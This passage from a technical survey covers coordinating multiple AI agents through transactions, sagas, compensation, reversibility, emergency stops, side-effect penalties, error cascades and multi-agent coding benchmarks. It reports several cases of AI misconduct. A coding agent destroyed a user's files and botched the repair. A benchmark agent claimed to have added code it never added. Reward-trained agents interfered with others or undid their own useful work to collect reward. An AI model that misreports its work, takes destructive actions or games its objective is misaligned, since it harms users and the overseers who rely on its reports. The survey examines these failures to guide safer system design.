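All of these results assume that the database can detect every dependency. It can't detect the one created when a person reads a provisional figure on a screen and types a decision into another transaction. Holding back all output until the commit prevents this, but that isn't possible if the transaction needs the person's input partway through. If the transaction then aborts and runs again, it may read different data, so Bernstein and colleagues conclude that it can't reuse the person's earlier answer. Likewise, if a manager approved an email at €40 and that attempt was aborted, the agent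 would have to ask again when it retried.

The model also lets transactions exchange messages only if the database stores those messages. Agents that talk in a separate chat break this condition. If the marketing agent had learned the price from a chat message, the database would have no record that the email depended on the price.

### Errors that surface after the commit

Reading only committed data would not have protected the shop, because the pricing agent finished normally and committed a wrong price that the database had no way to detect. Korth and colleagues describe such a transaction as committed "erroneously" and point out that standard recovery cannot undo it. Agents often make this kind of mistake, since a misread offer still produces a valid number.

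Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, describes an early design by Davies and Bjork for correcting errors that other transactions had already relied on. The database kept every past value and a chain of dependencies, so that a corrected value could reach each affected transaction. The bookkeeping and expected slowness deterred most people, and a researcher at Newcastle later showed that the dependency information grows exponentially.

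The usual alternative to undoing an action is compensation, which Gray traces to bookkeeping. Accountants correct a mistake by adding a new entry, and never alter the books. If someone has been underpaid, the correction is a second payment. The original error stays on record, which helps anyone who later investigates what happened.

Compensation usually involves decisions that a program can't derive from the data. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods. The purchase may have led the shop to order replacements from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop needs a policy on whether to cancel the order, whether to remove the name, and whether to give a refund or store credit. The other party may also charge for the reversal. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a guide to connecting business software, gives the example of airline cancellation fees.

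Korth and colleagues also give a test for complete compensation. Let *S* be the starting state. Let *X* be the history containing the mistaken transaction, the transactions that relied on it, and the compensation, and let *Y* be a history of only the transactions that relied on it. The compensation is sound if *X(S) = Y(S)* for some such *Y*, meaning that the final state could have resulted if the mistaken transaction had never run. For example, this holds if the mistake added 2 to a total, other transactions added further amounts, and the compensation subtracts 2.

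Their flight example fails the test. A plane has 95 of its 100 seats reserved. One transaction reserves the last 5, and the system rejects a second that requests 3. Then the first is cancelled. The plane is back to 95 reservations, but the second customer has no booking and would have had one if the first transaction had never run. Korth and colleagues consider this outcome acceptable, as most airlines would.

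The test fails because the second transaction takes a different path depending on what it reads. Language-model agents do this at almost every step, so compensation for their mistakes will rarely be sound in this sense. Correcting the lamp's price doesn't produce the campaign the marketing agent would have run if it had seen €50.

### Sagas

The best-known way to organise compensation is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in *SAGAS* (1987) for transactions that last hours or days. In one of their examples, a customer books several flights and pauses after each. Locking every flight until the customer finishes would make everyone else wait.

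A saga splits the job into steps *T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ*. Each step is a short transaction that commits immediately, and each except the last has a compensating step, *C₁* to *Cₙ₋₁*. The system guarantees one of two histories. Either all the steps run, or the first *j* of them run and the system then compensates for them in reverse order:

*T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁*

The last step needs no compensation because the saga is complete once that step commits. A compensating step offsets the effect of the original step without restoring the earlier state. For example, to cancel a seat reservation, it subtracts one from the current reservation count instead of writing back the old count.

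Other transactions can see a saga's intermediate results, which may look wrong. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a transfer that withdraws money in its first step and deposits it in its third. An audit between those steps would find money missing. They propose recording the sum in the database as funds in transit, so that the books balance after every step as long as the audit program includes that record.

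Sagas can also recover by going forward. If the system saves its progress before every step, it can resume after a crash without compensating for anything. This suits jobs that there is no reason to undo, such as paying interest on every account in a bank. It works only if every step eventually succeeds when retried.

A compensating step may also fail, for example if it needs a file that no longer exists. The saga can then neither finish nor go back. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing a second version of the step that works differently, or having a programmer repair it by hand. They admit that manual repair is inelegant but consider it practical, partly because the saga holds no locks while it waits.

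The undo steps do not always have to run in strict reverse order, and some can run in parallel, according to Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers. The shop, for example, can cancel the lamps and send customers a correction at the same time. Designers have to work out these details for each application, and *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of the research, found no accepted standard theory of compensation.

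### Reservations and safe retries

Compensation is easier if the first action was only provisional. In a reserve-then-confirm scheme, the purchasing agent asks the supplier to hold 300 lamps until 17:00. If someone checks the price and it is still €40, the agent confirms. Otherwise it cancels, and if it crashes, the hold expires without anyone having to act. This requires a supplier that offers holds, and other buyers cannot buy the lamps during the hold. The assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town causes the same problem, so it is sensible to set a short expiry time or require a small deposit.

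A reservation doesn't help when the agent can't tell whether its request got through. Suppose the purchasing agent places its order and the connection fails before the supplier replies. The shop may end up with no lamps if the agent does nothing, or with 600 if it orders again.

The solution is to make the action idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to €50 is already idempotent, but ordering 300 lamps is not. The agent can make the order idempotent by attaching a unique reference, called an idempotency key, and reusing it when it retries. The supplier's system detects the repeated reference and ignores the duplicate order.

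An idempotent action isn't necessarily reversible. An email can't be recalled even if the system guarantees to send it only once. Retrying an idempotent write can also do damage when other agents are changing the same data. If the pricing agent sets the price to €50, gets no reply and tries again ten minutes later, it may overwrite a change that another agent made in between.

### Why the undo must exist before the action

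Many actions destroy the information needed to reverse them. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes an entire database. Once it has run, the system has no record of what the database contained.

Their software therefore requires each reversible tool to have three parts. *Prepare* saves whatever the undo will need, in this case a copy of the database's structure and contents. *Exec* carries out the action. *Reverse* is a self-contained script that can restore the earlier state at any time until the agent commits. At the commit, the software deletes the saved material, because no further undo is allowed.

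Garcia-Molina and Salem had a similar concern about program code. An ordinary database can use its own log to clean up after a crash, but a saga needs its compensating programs, which the crash may destroy. They suggested that a saga's first step should store all the programs that later steps might need.

Another reason to prepare the undo in advance is that an AI agent may be unable to improvise one. Vanlightly's July 2025 blog post *Remediation* describes how Google's coding agent Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, didn't notice that it had failed, and then moved a user's files into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, the agent looked for the files in a place that had never existed. Vanlightly argues that the confusion that causes the damage also spoils the repair, so recovery should rely on backups and logs outside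 the agent's control. A stored *reverse* script meets this requirement better than asking the model to work out what to do.

The logs have to record enough detail for a person to know what to restore and whom to warn. For example, an entry should read "price of lamp changed from €50 to €40 at 9:00, read by marketing at 9:05 and purchasing at 9:06" rather than just "price changed".

### Three classes of action

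Gray sorted actions by what recovery requires. Some, such as writes to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo others, such as ordinary database changes. Nobody can undo the rest, which he called real actions. His examples include a cash dispenser paying out and an aeroplane's wing surfaces moving. A slightly different division is more useful for agents that share their work with others, because it separates actions that leave no trace from actions that someone can only offset.

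| Class | Examples | Fitting control |
|---|---|---|
| Undoable: restoring the old state leaves no trace | A draft that only its author has read; a price that nobody has seen | Act freely, and keep the old version |
| Compensable: a later action can offset the effect, perhaps at a cost | A hotel booking; an order that has not shipped | Prepare and log the inverse before acting |
| Irreversible: no available action removes the effect | An email that someone has read; cash paid out | Hold the action until the work it relies on is final |

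The ranked system of Lyu and colleagues refuses a call to a tool that has no inverse until every higher-priority agent has committed, then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar hold at the moment of commit. Only agents that need an irreversible step have to wait, while the rest continue in parallel.

Holding an action protects it against earlier work that is unfinished, but not against earlier work that is finished and wrong. The pricing agent committed at 9:00, so a marketing agent that waited for the commit would still have emailed the €40 price to 2,000 people. Catching that error requires a check on the content, such as a rule that flags price cuts above 10% or a person's approval of the email.

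An action can also move between classes over time. The price change belongs in the first row at 9:02 and in the second by 9:15. An email moves from the first row to the third once it goes out and someone reads it. A short delay before sending, such as the "undo send" feature in many email programs, keeps the email in the first row a little longer.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who controls the other party. Exchanges could cancel trades after the 2010 flash crash because their rules bound both buyer and seller, but the shop has no such power over its supplier. An action that a company could easily compensate for among its own agents may therefore be irreversible when it involves someone else's agents.

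### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo those it has already taken. If a program that transfers money stops after it has debited one account and before it has credited the other, the money is missing until someone completes or reverses the transfer. A database can reverse the debit automatically if both steps belong to one transaction. An agent that works through a web browser or several separate services has no such protection.

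Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that sagas make this problem worse. When a database aborts a transaction, it may kill the program that started it. This is harmless for an ordinary transaction, but it can leave a saga with several committed steps and no program to finish the saga or compensate for those steps. They propose a separate program that runs continuously, searches a table of unfinished sagas and carries out the missing steps. An agent platform could do the same if it keeps its list of unfinished work outside the agents.

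Suppose the marketing agent has split the mailing among three sub-agents, each emailing a third of the customers. If a manager stops the marketing agent, the sub-agents may keep sending emails unsupervised. Sub-agents left running this way are hard to find unless the platform recorded them when they started.

Garcia-Molina and Salem describe how to abort a saga with parallel branches. A branch can start another only through the component that manages the saga, so that component has a complete list of branches. When one branch calls for the saga to abort, the component first kills all the branches, then aborts their unfinished transactions, and finally compensates for the committed ones. Among AI agents, killing the branches first matters because a sub-agent that is still running could act again on something that the system has just compensated for. The component also reverses a sub-branch's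 work before it reverses the steps that the parent took before starting it.

An agent also can't always rely on its saved progress. Suppose a sub-agent starts after its parent's first step and saves its progress. If a crash then forces the parent back to a point before that step, the sub-agent can't resume from where it saved, because its work depends on a step that the system has undone.

A stopped agent may also leave locks in place. Giving each lock an expiry time solves this, but a paused agent may resume after its lock has expired and write as if it still held the lock. The shared record therefore has to reject writes from previous holders, for example by numbering the locks and accepting only writes with the latest number.

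Stopping an agent immediately is therefore not always safest. If an agent is halfway through changing 600 prices for a new tax rate, letting it finish may do less harm than leaving the shop with some prices at the old rate and some at the new one. An emergency stop works best between steps, at points where the designers have ensured that the shared state is consistent.

### Penalties for irreversible side effects

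Before language-model agents were common, AI-safety researchers tried to train agents to avoid harmful side effects that nobody had thought to forbid. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. Nobody can list every object the robot shouldn't break, so researchers looked for a general penalty on changes that the agent couldn't reverse.

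Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, based the penalty on which situations the agent can still bring about:

*d(s, b) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)*

*s* is the current state of the world, and *b* is a baseline state for comparison. *R(s, x)* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to state *x*. The penalty *d* is the average, over all *N* possible states, of how much harder each is to reach from *s* than from *b*. The agent receives its task reward minus a multiple of *d*. If there are four possible states, all fully reachable from the baseline, and breaking the vase puts two of them permanently out of reach, *d* is 2/4, or 0.5.

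*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) replaced states with goals. The agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and is penalized for how much each action changes its ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

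Choosing a baseline is difficult, especially when other people or agents are present. The obvious choice, the state in which the agent started, gives the agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that others make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a simulated sushi restaurant, in which a dish travels on a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. In the shop, an agent trained this way might block every email and order its colleagues tried to send.

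An alternative is to compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo its own useful work. In another test, the agent's task was to rescue a vase from a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. The agent could collect the reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

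Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by restarting the comparison at each step, so that the agent compares each action only with doing nothing from that moment on. But an agent that has opened a door then faces no penalty for leaving it open, because the open door is now part of the baseline. A rule meant to limit irreversible effects therefore gives the agent no reason to undo the effects it has already caused.

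In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later proposed rewarding the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, excluding tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a default course of action. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result. Groups of language-model agents are far from deterministic, and predicting what the other agents would have done by default is hard.

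Two other papers extended the approach. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a more complex game in which patterns grow and die, and found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to reduce side effects. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) made the agent's reward depend partly on how well others could still pursue their own goals afterwards. This addresses the sushi problem more directly, since taking away the customer's meal makes the customer worse off.

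Lyu and colleagues and Mohammadi and colleagues built systems for language-model agents that rely on labelled tools instead of training to judge reversibility. Each tool is labelled by whether its effect is reversible, and the surrounding software enforces the matching rule. This requires no baseline and gives no agent a reason to obstruct the others. But a fixed label is cruder than a penalty that depends on the state of the world, because a tool for changing prices has the same label whether nobody has read the new price or 2,000 customers have.

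## Theory: how one agent's error or action sets off others

The mistaken €40 price became costly because other agents acted on it. This was an error cascade, in which a false statement spreads because agents accept it and build on it. Reid and colleagues imagine a larger cascade at a factory, where a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent moves workers from other products, and a logistics agent books a fleet of lorries.

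In an action cascade, one action leads to further actions even though every statement the agents rely on is true. In another example from the same report, a retailer's sales agent spots a craze for retro games consoles and forecasts a surge in demand. An inventory agent orders enough stock to meet the demand expected at the current price, while a pricing agent raises the price by 250% to profit from the surge. The higher price drives buyers away just as the consoles arrive.

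An action can also trigger itself. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS (2026), warns that a program started by a message in a queue may send its output back to the same queue because of a configuration error, which starts the program again. Fact-checking would have stopped the factory's lorries, but it would have found nothing wrong with the retailer's forecast or the messages in the queue.

### Chains

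The simplest model is a line of agents, each working from the previous one's output. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a chain of *t* steps succeeds with probability *pᵗ*. A ten-step chain succeeds about 60% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. The same increase in reliability raises the length of the longest chain that succeeds at least half the time from 13 steps to 68.

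In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state that the formula assumes every step has the same, independent chance of success and nobody corrects an error later. They tested the first assumption by having models keep a running total over many turns, with mistakes planted in the record of earlier turns. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more of them, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. The formula can therefore be too optimistic for agents that don't reason first.

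It is too pessimistic if somebody checks the work along the way. If a check after each step catches and corrects half of the errors, ten steps succeed 78% of the time instead of 60%. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further by putting every step to a vote. Their system asks a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer leads every other by *v* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

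1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵛ)

With *p* = 0.95 and a lead of three votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 6,900 steps, and the ten-step chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. The system completed a puzzle of just over a million moves without an error. The puzzle was unusually well suited to this method because the steps were known in advance and each had one right answer. The formula also assumes that the votes are independent.

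### Branching

An agent's output often goes to several others. Suppose each error reaches *k* agents, and each accepts it with probability *q*. One error then produces *kq* new errors on average, and each of those can produce *kq* more. If *kq* is below 1, the cascade dies out, and the expected total, including the original error, is 1/(1 − *kq*). With four recipients who each accept 20% of errors, *kq* is 0.8 and the expected total is five errors.

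If the recipients accept 30% of errors, *kq* is 1.2 and each generation is larger than the last on average. After ten generations, the expected total is about 32 errors. Growth isn't certain, because all four recipients reject the original error 24% of the time. About 60% of errors die out by chance, either at this first step or in a later generation. The other 40% keep spreading as long as there are new agents to reach.

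The same arithmetic applies to actions, with *k* as the number of further actions that one action could trigger and *q* as the chance that it triggers each. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies it to agents that create helper agents, counting only helpers that receive permission to do something irreversible. If each agent with permission creates ten helpers and 5% of them also receive permission, *kq* is 0.5. One original agent then leads to an average of two agents with permission, including itself. This average stays the same however widely the other helpers search in isolated copies of the system.

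The threshold also determines how much it helps to make each agent safer. Suppose every agent with permission has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. With *kq* at 0.8, the risk for the whole cascade is about 0.5%, and halving the risk per agent halves the total. With four helpers and a 30% chance of permission for each (*kq* = 1.2), 40% of cascades never end. An endless cascade eventually produces a disaster however small the risk per agent, so the total risk can't fall below 40%. Real cascades do end, because the money runs out if nothing else stops them first, but above the threshold safer agents may still reduce the overall risk much less than their developers expect.

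### Repeated exposure

An agent may hear the same claim several times, from different colleagues or in successive rounds of discussion. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model each exposure as a separate attempt at persuasion. If each attempt succeeds with probability *b*, the chance that the agent has accepted the claim after *m* exposures is

1 − (1 − *b*)ᵐ

With *b* = 0.2, the chance is 20% after one exposure, 49% after three, 67% after five and 89% after ten.

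Repetition also helps an error spread, because an agent that has accepted it may repeat it until corrected. Suppose each agent in a team hears from four others, *b* is 0.05, and a mistaken agent has a 10% chance of being corrected in each round. An error then produces only 0.2 new errors per round, but it lasts ten rounds on average, so it produces an average of two in total. In the model of Xie and colleagues, an error in such a team grows at first if *b* times the number of neighbours exceeds the chance of correction per round.

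### When the agents share a model

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so the failure of one does not change the probability that the next will fail. Agents built on the same model break this assumption. If a model always accepts one in five false claims and always rejects the rest, its average acceptance rate is 20%. The chance that it accepts a randomly chosen false claim at least once in five exposures is also 20%, not the 67% the formula gives.

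A false claim that gets past one copy gets past all of them, so an average *kq* below the threshold can hide errors that no agent in the team will stop. In a team where each agent has four recipients, for example, the average *kq* is 0.8 if all four accept the same one in five false claims. Everyone they tell accepts those claims too.

Real models fall between full independence and identical behaviour. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.73 to 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. Mixing models therefore helps, but less than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes that *n* models are worth as

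*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an *r* of 0.39 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models is worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Many of the items were ones on which people also disagree, so the overlap may be smaller for plain facts.

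Models can make the same mistakes even on questions with clear answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models it studied failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models overlap more in their mistakes.

Agents can also influence one another directly. Reid and colleagues describe a conformity bias, in which the pressure to agree rises with the number of agents that already agree. The fifth exposure may then persuade an agent more than the first did, in which case the formula would understate the spread.

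### Two booksellers

A feedback loop between two automated sellers shows an action cascade without any false statement. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), the biologist Michael Eisen describes how he followed the prices of two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. The sellers traded as profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

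0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The prices rose by about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days. When Eisen's colleague first looked, the copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. At 27% a day, a price of $135 would take about 51 days to reach that peak.

Each seller's rule was sensible on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspects that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Against a competitor with a fixed price of $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06. The problem arose because each seller based its price on the other's. In such a loop, prices grow whenever the product of the multipliers is above 1. If bordeebook's margin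 had been only 0.1%, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly.

Locks would not have stopped this price rise, and the sellers could reverse it only once somebody noticed. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

### What each control changes

Take the team in which each error reaches four agents and each accepts it with probability 0.3, so that *kq* is 1.2. The main controls act on different parts of this calculation:

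| Control | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A check at each handoff that stops half of the errors agents would otherwise accept | *q* falls to 0.15 | The cascade dies out after 2.5 errors on average |
| A fan-out limit of two recipients per agent | *k* falls to 2 | The same |
| A rate limit of one round per hour instead of one per minute | Only the speed | The same growth, 60 times slower |
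| A circuit breaker that trips at 20 errors | Only the total | Growth until the 20th error, plus whatever is already under way |

**Checks at handoffs.** A check lowers *q* only if it catches errors the recipients would have accepted. A second copy of the same model may catch mostly errors the recipients would have rejected anyway. Comparing the figure with the original chart or last year's sales would be a more independent check, and would probably have caught the 105,000 units. In an action cascade, the check has to test the action instead of the facts, for example by refusing any book price above $1,000. With prices starting at $135, that rule would have stopped the two sellers on the ninth day.

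**Fan-out limits.** A limit on which agents may inform or trigger others also removes links that agents could use to compare answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate this trade-off for 32 agents that each have a 65% chance of being right. To reach 90% accuracy by majority vote, each agent needs to hear from at least 16 others. In their example, if recipients accept a third of the false claims they receive, an error dies out only when each agent has fewer than 25 links. If they accept two thirds, each agent must have fewer than 12, so no network meets both requirements. If they accept a sixth, errors die out even in a fully connected network, so better checks can make a fan-out limit unnecessary. The calculation assumes that agents form their opinions independently. Copies of one model would need more links to reach the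 same accuracy, and might not reach it at all.

**Rate limits.** If the two booksellers had changed their prices weekly instead of daily, the prices would have doubled every three weeks instead of every three days. The extra time helps only if somebody is watching. Rate limits matter most for retries, because each failure triggers more work. Nextpoint, a software company, gives the example of five services that call one another in a chain. If each makes three attempts, one request can turn into 3⁵ = 243 attempts at the last service, which may have failed because it was overloaded. To prevent this, Amazon retries at only one point in the chain and limits the number of retries.

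AWS uses a circuit breaker that counts how often a program has run in one chain of requests and stops it after about 16 runs. This is enough for a simple loop, but it doesn't limit how many new actions each action triggers. If every action triggered two more, 16 generations would contain 65,535 actions, so a breaker also needs to count the total. According to Nextpoint, the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker also objects that circuit breakers are hard to test because they switch the system into a different mode. Amazon prefers to set an allowance for retries and, once it is used up, to permit them only at a slow fixed rate.

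A breaker can also count risk instead of actions. Wang proposes a fixed risk budget for the whole task. Each time the system lets an agent do something irreversible, it deducts the estimated risk of that action. With a budget of 1% and a risk of at most 0.1% per permission, the system can grant ten permissions. The chance of any disaster is then at most 1%, even if the agents' failures are correlated, because the chance that at least one event happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. The estimates have to be right for the requests that agents actually make. If half of all requests are harmless and the other half carry a 0.2% risk, the average risk is 0.1%. But if agents pass on only the risky requests, each permission carries twice the risk that the system deducts.

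### What the models leave out

All of these models reduce an agent's response to an error to a single number, although the agent may reject the error, pass it on or turn it into a different one. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent responded to several kinds of error, then combined the responses along the workflow to predict how strongly errors would affect the final output. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly.

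The branching model also assumes an endless supply of similar agents. In a small test by Niu and colleagues, six copies of one AI model were all connected to each other, and an error planted in one copy spread to an average of 1.67 of the other five. The branching model would predict further growth at that rate, but the cascade stopped because every copy that could accept the error had done so in the first round. The researchers had given each copy a private source with a stated reliability, and only copies with weak sources accepted the error.

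The models also don't weight errors by harm, so twenty wrong drafts count for more than one wrong payment, even though the payment may be the only error that nobody can undo. They also leave out corrections, which travel over the same links as errors. A fan-out limit that keeps a false price from reaching most of the team can also keep the retraction from agents that need it, so the system should let corrections through to every agent that received the original claim.

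## Experiments on agents that share files, databases and servers

Lyu and colleagues built ten workloads designed to make two agents interfere with each other, including the one that produced the failed repair on the server cluster. They took five tasks from a simulated office with calendars, email and customer records, and five from a collection of faults on live server clusters. The tasks in both collections are independent of one another, so the researchers wrote a second task to conflict with each one they chose. A run counted as correct only if its result was serializable.

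Uncoordinated agents finished about 1.5 times as fast as agents working in turn, but they got the right result in only 13 of 100 runs. A useful control therefore has to restore the right result while keeping most of that speed.

### Coding agents working on the same program

The largest tests of agents working together come from programming. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents each build a different new feature for the same program. They work in separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. When they finish, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The two features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code.

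Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the success rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Those tasks came from only three sets of related features, so the rate of decline may differ on other tasks.

Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps and reduced merge conflicts, but they did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents mostly used messages to agree on who would edit which lines. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed which values their code should use, and the merged program failed. As with the agents on the server cluster, their changes were separate but incompatible.

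Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, an agent was told its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain the check. Its partner could not have found out because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

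In May 2026, CooperBench (2026), which maintains the benchmark, reported results for the newer GPT-5.5 on the full set of tasks. This time the two equal partners could also exchange code through Git, the standard tool for sharing and merging versions of a program.

| Set-up | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal partners with Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
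| A lead agent and a helper, with a shared task list and notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The gap between two partners and one agent had almost closed, but better models were probably not the main reason. In a test on 50 of the pairs, CooperBench also ran GPT-5.5 partners that could only send messages. They passed 13 pairs, compared with 24 for one agent and 28 for partners with Git. With messages alone, the newer model still did about half as well with a partner as on its own. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio for Claude Opus 4.6, with two plain partners passing 13 of 47 pairs and one agent passing 26. Access to a partner's code seems to help more than messages about it.

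Git also introduced a new failure. In 32% of the full set, the two partners submitted identical code. They had kept fetching each other's changes until both had the solution to one feature and the solution to the other was lost.

The lead agent helped because it had to produce a single combined version, which typically kept it working for two minutes after the helper had finished. Without the shared notes, passes fell from 31 of 50 pairs to 15 of 46, and without the shared task list they fell to 20 of 48. But the advantage over a single agent may depend on the surrounding software. When CooperBench (2026) ran the comparison with a different agent program, the lead and helper passed 29 of 50 pairs and a single agent passed 28.

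Dividing the work into roles seems to help weaker models most. *TeamBench* (2026) tested 13 models with enforced roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher as a team than alone, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, gained 2.2 points. Some models did worse as a team.

Working in turn avoids most of the merging problem. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested several arrangements on the 14 pairs whose features were most entangled. Agents working in parallel passed 2 pairs, while agents working in turn, each starting from the previous one's code, passed 5, the same as a single agent. The most common remaining failure was that the second agent broke the first one's feature. The researchers therefore had each agent leave a runnable test of its feature that later agents had to keep passing, which raised the score to 8. On another 14 pairs, where no such breakages had occurred,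 the tests did not help, and the score went from 9 to 8.

These samples are small and each arrangement ran once, so the rankings are tentative. A separate count also favors taking turns. In 7 of 28 pairs, agents working in parallel broke a feature that a single agent had got right, while agents taking turns did so in none.

Planning the division of work in advance did not remove the problem, because nobody knows exactly which code a feature will change until an agent has written the feature. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that agents claim the code they intend to change and adjust the claim as they learn more. As of July 2026, its main test, on 30 CooperBench pairs, had been planned but not run. *CooperAgents* offers a simpler option, a system that lets agents work in parallel, tests whether their changes merge, and falls back to taking turns if they don't. The system fell back to taking turns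 on all 20 entangled pairs, but on a small job with separable parts it kept the parallel version and finished about twice as fast.

### A fixed order with notices

Lyu and colleagues tried to keep the speed of parallel work on live systems, where agents have no separate copies to merge. Their software, CoAgent, sits between the agents and their tools and works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, the software puts them in order. The final result has to match what they would have produced by working one at a time in that order.
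2. Every tool declares what it reads and what it changes. If its effect is reversible, it also prepares a way to undo it.
3. When an agent reads something, the software shows it the changes made so far by agents before it in the order, and hides changes by agents after it.
4. A change takes effect at once. If an agent further down the order has already changed the same thing, the software undoes that change, applies the new one and puts the two in the right order.
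5. If an agent further down the order has already read the thing that changed, the software sends it a notice with the new value. The agent judges whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work.
6. An action that nobody can undo waits until every agent earlier in the order has committed.

In the third step, the software must show an agent an earlier state that may no longer exist. For files, it keeps old copies. For something it can't copy, such as the list of programs running on a server, it records the list after every change. If neither method works, it temporarily undoes the later changes on the live system, performs the read and notifies the agents whose changes it undid.

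The fourth step depends on the kind of change. Suppose a lamp costs €50, and a pricing agent is meant to act before a tax agent. The tax agent adds 20%, which makes €60, before the pricing agent sets the price to €40. The software restores the €50, sets the price to €40 and adds the 20% again, which gives €48. If the tax agent had instead set the price to €55 regardless of the old price, the software would leave the €55 in place, because the tax agent would have overwritten the €40 anyway.

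On the server cluster, agent A came first in the order and agent B second. B had already copied a faulty service when A repaired the original, so the software notified B of the change. B reread the original, concluded that only one setting in its copy was wrong, and corrected it with a single command, finishing 6.4 seconds after A's change. With an optimistic check, B had to start again and needed about 29 seconds. A's list of faulty services still left out B's copy, but this was now correct because the copy did not yet exist at A's place in the order.

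The whole run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than without coordination and 17 seconds less than working in turn. The averages over all ten workloads are similar:

| Method | Correct results | Speed, compared with working in turn | Tokens, compared with working in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5 times | About the same |
| Locking | Far more than without coordination | 1.04 times | Substantially more |
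| Optimistic check, with a full restart | Far more than without coordination | 0.93 times | 1.83 times |
| CoAgent | About 5 points below working in turn | 1.4 times | 1.15 times |

Locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per run, and the optimistic check to 0.95 restarts. Both problems came mainly from the agents' broad reading.

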